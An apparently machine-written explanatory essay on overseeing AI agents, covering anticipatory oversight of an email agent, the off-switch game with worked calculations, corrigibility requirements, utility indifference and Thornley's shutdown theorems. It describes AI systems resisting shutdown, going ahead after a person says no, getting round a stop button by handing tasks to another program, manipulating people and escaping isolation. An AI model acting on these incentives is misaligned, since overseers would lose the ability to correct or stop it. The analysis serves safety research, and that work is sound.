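Suppose two group leaders write identical agendas with a small gap, and only one receives the unusual message that exposes it. It seems unfair that only she should be in trouble when both took equal care. Baum and colleagues reply that bad luck doesn't make her careless, since she can be answerable without being at fault. They accept that some luck remains, and regard it as part of having a role with responsibilities. This protects her from undeserved blame, but unlike the other leader, she still has to face her angry co-authors.

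A second worry is that an agenda, a schedule of inspections and a folder of revisions could exist on paper without affecting anything the agent does, while making people feel in control and helping the provider satisfy regulators. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this danger of "oversight theatre". They argue that their requirements make it easier to recognise, because a real agenda contains reasons and a real inspection looks at patterns over time. This reply is less convincing than their first, because a company could produce documents that give reasons and examine patterns over time, and still ignore them.

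A better safeguard follows from their account, which requires the agent's behaviour to change when the agenda changes. The group leader could change the agenda in a test copy of the system so that journalists have priority over students, then send the same simulated messages to the original and the copy. If both decline the same people, the agenda isn't controlling the agent.

Baum and colleagues largely agree with the old objection that rules cannot cover every situation, and they do not expect a complete list. The agenda, which improves after each inspection, gives the agent considerations to apply to unfamiliar cases and guidance on when to ask.

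However, an agent can ask for help with an unfamiliar case only if it recognises it as unfamiliar. The agent that sent the draft to a criminal saw an ordinary request from a known address. Inspection would lead to a better rule, but only after the leak. It therefore makes sense to treat actions differently according to whether people can undo them. If the agent declines a meeting by mistake, the group leader can apologise and find another time, so she can wait for such errors and learn from them. She can't retrieve a manuscript from a stranger, so she might require the agent to get her approval before sending one, even to its authors.

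Anticipatory oversight also takes time, and an overworked group leader may skip inspections however good the software is. Students can contest the agent's decisions only if they know that an agent made them and have someone to complain to. Baum and colleagues accept that the framework depends on institutions to provide this time, information and complaints channel. They also think that current agents probably do not meet the framework's technical requirements. They conclude that people should not deploy high-risk agents yet if that is right and if anticipatory oversight is necessary to control them. They leave open whether deploying one would also violate Article 14, because the oversight that Article 14 requires depends on the risks and the context.

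### Does the agent have to understand the agenda?

Some of the agenda requires no understanding. A mail server can block every manuscript addressed to someone who is not on the list of authors, without understanding what a manuscript is. To enforce such a limit, the group leader needs only a machine that reliably conforms to it.

The considerations are more demanding. Suppose the agenda allows the agent to decline interviews with journalists it doesn't know. A message then arrives from a newspaper's address, but the writer is a long-standing collaborator who is writing an article about their joint work. The permission no longer applies, and the agent has to recognise this even though nobody wrote an exception. Baum and colleagues think moral reasons often work this way, with a fact that supports an action in one case possibly counting against it in another, so they want agents to track reasons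 and not only rules.

An email agent that only matches new messages to old examples is like the boy who memorized the proof about odd numbers. It will do well until a case differs in some way that matters. The agent needs the ability to see which facts bear on a decision and to change its decision when those facts change, like the girl who understood the proof. If understanding an agenda means having that ability, the proposal does need an agent that understands.

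But as with the self-driving car, the only understanding the agent needs is the ability to respond to the relevant reasons. It could give students the priority they should have without caring about anyone's education.

Current models may not have much of this ability. Baum and colleagues cite Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), who found that language models do well on tidy ethical cases but struggle to pick out the morally relevant facts from many other details, which make up most of an inbox.

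People can make up for an agent's poor understanding by setting stricter limits and having it escalate more often, but this takes more of their time. If the email agent refers 10 per cent of its 480 messages to the group leader, she spends 24 minutes a day on them at 30 seconds each. If it understands so little that it has to refer half of them, she spends two hours.

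## The off-switch game: when a system has reason to accept correction

A stop button gives the group leader control only if the agent leaves it working. A capable agent might get around the button, for instance by passing its tasks to a second program before she pressed it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. They argue that a rational agent would by default have an incentive to resist.

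A machine built to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on even without an instinct for survival, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and three co-authors looked for conditions under which a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), describes a game with one machine, one person and one decision.

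### Act, switch off or wait

Suppose a machine is thinking of booking a hotel for a woman. Let U be the value of the booking to her, which is negative if she would be better off without it. The machine aims to do whatever is best for her, but it is unsure what U is. It has three options:

- Act: It books the hotel without giving her a chance to stop it. The expected value is E[U].
- Switch itself off: Nothing happens, and the value is 0.
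- Wait: It tells her the plan and lets her stop it. If she judges correctly, she allows the booking when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the expected value is E[max(U, 0)].

Waiting is never worse on average than the other two options, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 for every value of U.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Then

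acting yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

waiting yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The machine expects the booking to be good for her, but it still gains 4 by waiting, because she would stop the booking if it were bad. If the machine were certain that U was +10, both options would yield 10, so it would gain nothing by waiting.

The machine also gains from waiting only if her decision carries information about U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. The machine has to treat her pressing the switch as evidence that its plan was bad, which is one way of tracking her reasons.

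This kind of control is attractive because the machine's own reasoning gives it a reason to accept correction, without an added rule telling it to obey. But it has that reason only while it is uncertain and trusts her judgement.

### How often can she be wrong?

Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the booking is good or bad. Waiting then yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

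This is more than 4 only while e is below one third. As the machine grows more confident in its plan, it has reason to tolerate fewer mistakes:

| Probability that the booking is good | Acting yields | Waiting yields | Waiting is better while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2 per cent |
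| 100 per cent | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never better |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the last row holds in general, so a machine that is certain what the person wants has reason to wait only if she never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that when people make mistakes, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

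Real people are probably more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the probability that she allows the act at

1 / (1 + exp(−U / β))

where a larger β means worse judgement. If β is 10, she wrongly stops the good booking 27 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 12 per cent of the time. Waiting then yields about 5.4, which still beats acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error.

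Sometimes a machine should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The difficulty is that the machine has to decide for itself whose judgement is too poor to defer to.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty, which designers might add to keep a machine deferential, gave it more incentive to wait but made it less useful. The loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

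Waiting also takes up the person's time. If she errs 10 per cent of the time and each question takes time worth c to her, waiting in the first example yields 6.8 − c, so it is worthwhile only if c is below 2.8. At 99 per cent confidence, waiting gains at most 0.2, and almost any value of c outweighs that. An email agent is probably in this position with most of its 480 daily messages. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when a machine should turn to a person who can supervise only some of its decisions.

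### Hearing "no" and going ahead

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small doubt about whether a person will answer correctly can remove a machine's incentive to ask. In his example, an assistant called Rob can book a hotel for Alice and believes its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is always right. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better by not asking. People misspeak, lie about what they want and deceive themselves, so a well-informed machine could easily put the chance above 1.2 per cent.

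Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. A machine that defers does what the person decides, whereas a machine that only learns hears her answer and then makes its own choice. Suppose the woman in the first example is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and she says no. The probability that the booking is good is then

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

so going ahead has an expected value of about 0.73 × 10 − 0.27 × 20, or roughly 1.8. The machine has listened to her objection and has reason to book the hotel anyway.

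Neth accepts that a machine that ignores such an unreliable person is acting rationally given what it believes, but its starting beliefs may be strange. The game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people value, because the machine would always defer. If it defers only when it starts with suitable beliefs, designers have to specify those beliefs, which is presumably just as hard.

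Neth argues that even a rare failure could be irreversible, and gives Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. He also sees no good reason to expect failures to be rare. The guarantee assumes a machine that maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly, and nothing in the design of a language model obviously makes it work that way. The game therefore describes an idealised agent's incentive, and researchers would have to test whether a particular model behaves as if it had that incentive.

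### A plus sign instead of a minus

Neth's machine correctly understands that it is uncertain. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a machine with a mistake in its model of what the person values. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine tries to serve a person whose goals it has to learn.)

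In his example, a risky act is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe act is worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have written a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the machine values the risky act at either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than 1, so the machine chooses the risky act whatever the person tells it about which one applies.

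The faulty machine causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, which averages out to a loss of 2.5 per case. No other case yields more than 2, so the person expects to lose overall whatever instructions she gives. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty machine's calculations give it no reason to obey.

Carey then has the programmers build in a command that shuts the machine down whenever the person gives it. The person can ask for the safe act and shut the machine down if it starts on the risky one. This yields 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if Carey gives the machine a way to avoid situations where the command works, the faulty machine uses it and the person expects to lose again.

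People need a shutdown command most when everything else has gone wrong, so Carey argues that it should depend on one small part that engineers can verify, not on the machine's entire model of human values. This is a strong objection to relying on the off-switch game alone, because the mistake that makes a machine dangerous can also remove its reason to stop.

### When nothing is left to learn

A machine that is unsure what people want has reason to ask them, watch them and read what they have written. As it learns, it moves down the rows of the table above. Once it has learned everything it can, it may have no reason left to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this objection as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to Russell's research group. Three of the four people who wrote *Corrigibility* worked at the institute.

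If the machine has learned the truth, it may do no harm by ceasing to defer. The objection is more serious if the designers gave it the wrong method of learning. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Its uncertainty about which drug to use gives it no reason to question the method its designers chose.

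Hadfield-Menell and colleagues provide a partial reply. A machine that knows exactly what a woman values would still have reason to ask her before booking a hotel, because she may know something it doesn't, such as that the hotel flooded this morning. But the machine may also know things that she doesn't, and Garber and colleagues (2025) found that private information can lead even a machine with the right aims to resist shutdown.

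Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their game the person is the machine's only source of information about U. If the machine could learn about U elsewhere, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore adds a third condition to uncertainty and trust: the machine cannot get the same information without her.

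### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Another approach is to specify corrigible behaviour directly. Soares and colleagues proposed five requirements for a machine with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't try to get the button pressed.
4. Any other machines it builds also obey shutdown commands.
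5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Rewarding a machine for shutting down when someone presses a button can give it a reason to interfere with the button's use. Suppose the machine expects a value of 10 from its normal work. If the reward for shutdown is 5, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the reward is 15, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the expected value of its work changes.

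Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had proposed utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward so that it always equals what the machine would expect if nobody pressed the button. The version that Soares and colleagues examine fails in two ways.

First, the machine has no reason to preserve its shutdown mechanism, because the adjusted reward would compensate it for any loss from a botched shutdown. If it wrote software to run the cranes on a building site, for example, it wouldn't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the cranes obey the shutdown button too.

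Second, the machine can gain by having the button pressed when it is unlucky. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to it if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the machine would expect 10 in that case, and the adjusted reward for shutdown would also be 10. The expected value it calculates would double, although the coin would be no more likely to land heads.

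Later proposals avoid some of these problems. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts correction. It claims to meet every requirement except the fourth, which it covers with an extension. It also points out that the off-switch game assumes a machine that already tries to serve people, which designers don't yet know how to ensure.

*The Oversight Game* also describes the work of Nayebi (2025), who ranks a machine's aims in strict order, so that no amount of a lower aim can outweigh a higher one. This doesn't require the machine to be uncertain about what people want. But if shutting down on command came first, the machine might waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down, a danger Soares and colleagues had already noticed.

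Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) that designers could make shutdown the machine's goal. If it escaped human control, it would shut itself down instead of doing harm. They deliberately give up the third requirement. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a machine might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks.

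### Why patient agents are harder to stop

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asks how far these difficulties depend on the details of a particular proposal. The paper begins with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero presumably doesn't know that people can shut it down and has no way of stopping them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. If an agent knows about its off switch and can interfere with it, the outcome also depends on what the agent wants.

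He proves three theorems about such agents. The first is roughly that an agent that prefers its button unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. Suppose running is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0. If the agent leaves the button alone, there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will press it, so its expected value is 7. If interfering cuts that chance to 10 per cent, its expected value rises to 9.

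The second theorem suggests that an agent able to distinguish between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether someone presses the button. According to the third, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether someone presses the button later. An agent needs patience for any long task.

Each theorem depends on conditions that look harmless. One is that the agent's preference between two options doesn't change when a third becomes available. Thornley wants designers to look for a condition they could safely make an agent violate.

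Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent that prefers to keep running might still stop when a person asks it to. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason not to defy them.

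This reply relies on the same trust as the off-switch game, and it works best when the agent hasn't interfered before the request arrives. An agent that expects the request may act early to avoid it. Thorstad also focuses mainly on whether agents would ignore urgent warnings and cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He may be right that Thornley's theorems don't show this to be likely. But the group leader needs her agent to stop for much smaller mistakes, when her request gives it weaker evidence that anything is wrong. Researchers also test directly whether current models stop when told to, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn records of agents' past work into such tests.

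Thornley's own proposal is an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would care how much it achieved in two hours or in five, but would have no preference between running for two hours and running for five. This differs from indifference because a small bonus for the longer run would make an indifferent agent prefer it, while Thornley's agent would still have no preference. It would therefore have no reason to give anything up in order to run longer.

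Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, trained simple agents to behave in roughly this way. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. They learned to choose between the shorter and longer games almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

Thorstad objects that an agent made safe in this way gives up a lot of value. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one. An ordinary agent would choose the long game. An agent that chose each game half of the time would average 50.5 coins, yet Cullen and colleagues' measure would still count it as perfectly useful because it does as well as possible in each game. They accept that the measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss may be acceptable for a system that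 could do great harm, but it would be a strange thing to build into an email agent, since tasks that take longer are often more valuable.

### Limits that hold whatever the machine concludes

The group leader can also use controls that don't depend on the agent's reasons. She can withdraw its password, have the mail server block certain messages, or run it on a computer whose power she can cut. If these measures are secure, they work no matter how certain the agent is, and even if its values contain a sign error.

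Their main drawback is that they also block good actions. In the first example, a machine with no access to the booking system yields 0, compared with 4 if it acts freely and 8 if it waits for someone with perfect judgement. Someone also has to decide in advance what to block, and a limit on sending manuscripts doesn't stop an agent from turning away too many students.

Such limits fail if the machine gets around them, as the models in the ExploitGym test did when they escaped their intended isolation. A stop command also fails if it comes too late or if no competent overseer is there to give it. Relying on the machine's reasons to accept correction fails when the machine is overconfident, distrusts the person or misunderstands what she values. It also requires people to spend time answering questions, and leaves useful work undone while the machine waits.

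Soares and colleagues doubt that restraint is a sound basis for controlling a very capable system. If a toaster design burns bread, they say, engineers shouldn't add a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build a machine that never has an incentive to resist. That is a reasonable aim, but Carey's sign error shows why people would still want a stop command that works when the designers fail.

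Giving a machine reasons to accept correction and also putting a barrier around it is safer than doing either alone, though the benefit is easy to exaggerate. Suppose the machine's reasons for accepting correction fail 5 per cent of the time, and the barrier also fails 5 per cent of the time in tests. If the failures were independent, both controls would fail in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent of cases. But a machine that has stopped accepting correction may also try to get through the barrier. If it succeeds half of the time, both controls fail in 2.5 per cent of cases, ten times as many. Engineers who test a barrier only on cooperative machines will therefore overestimate how well it protects.
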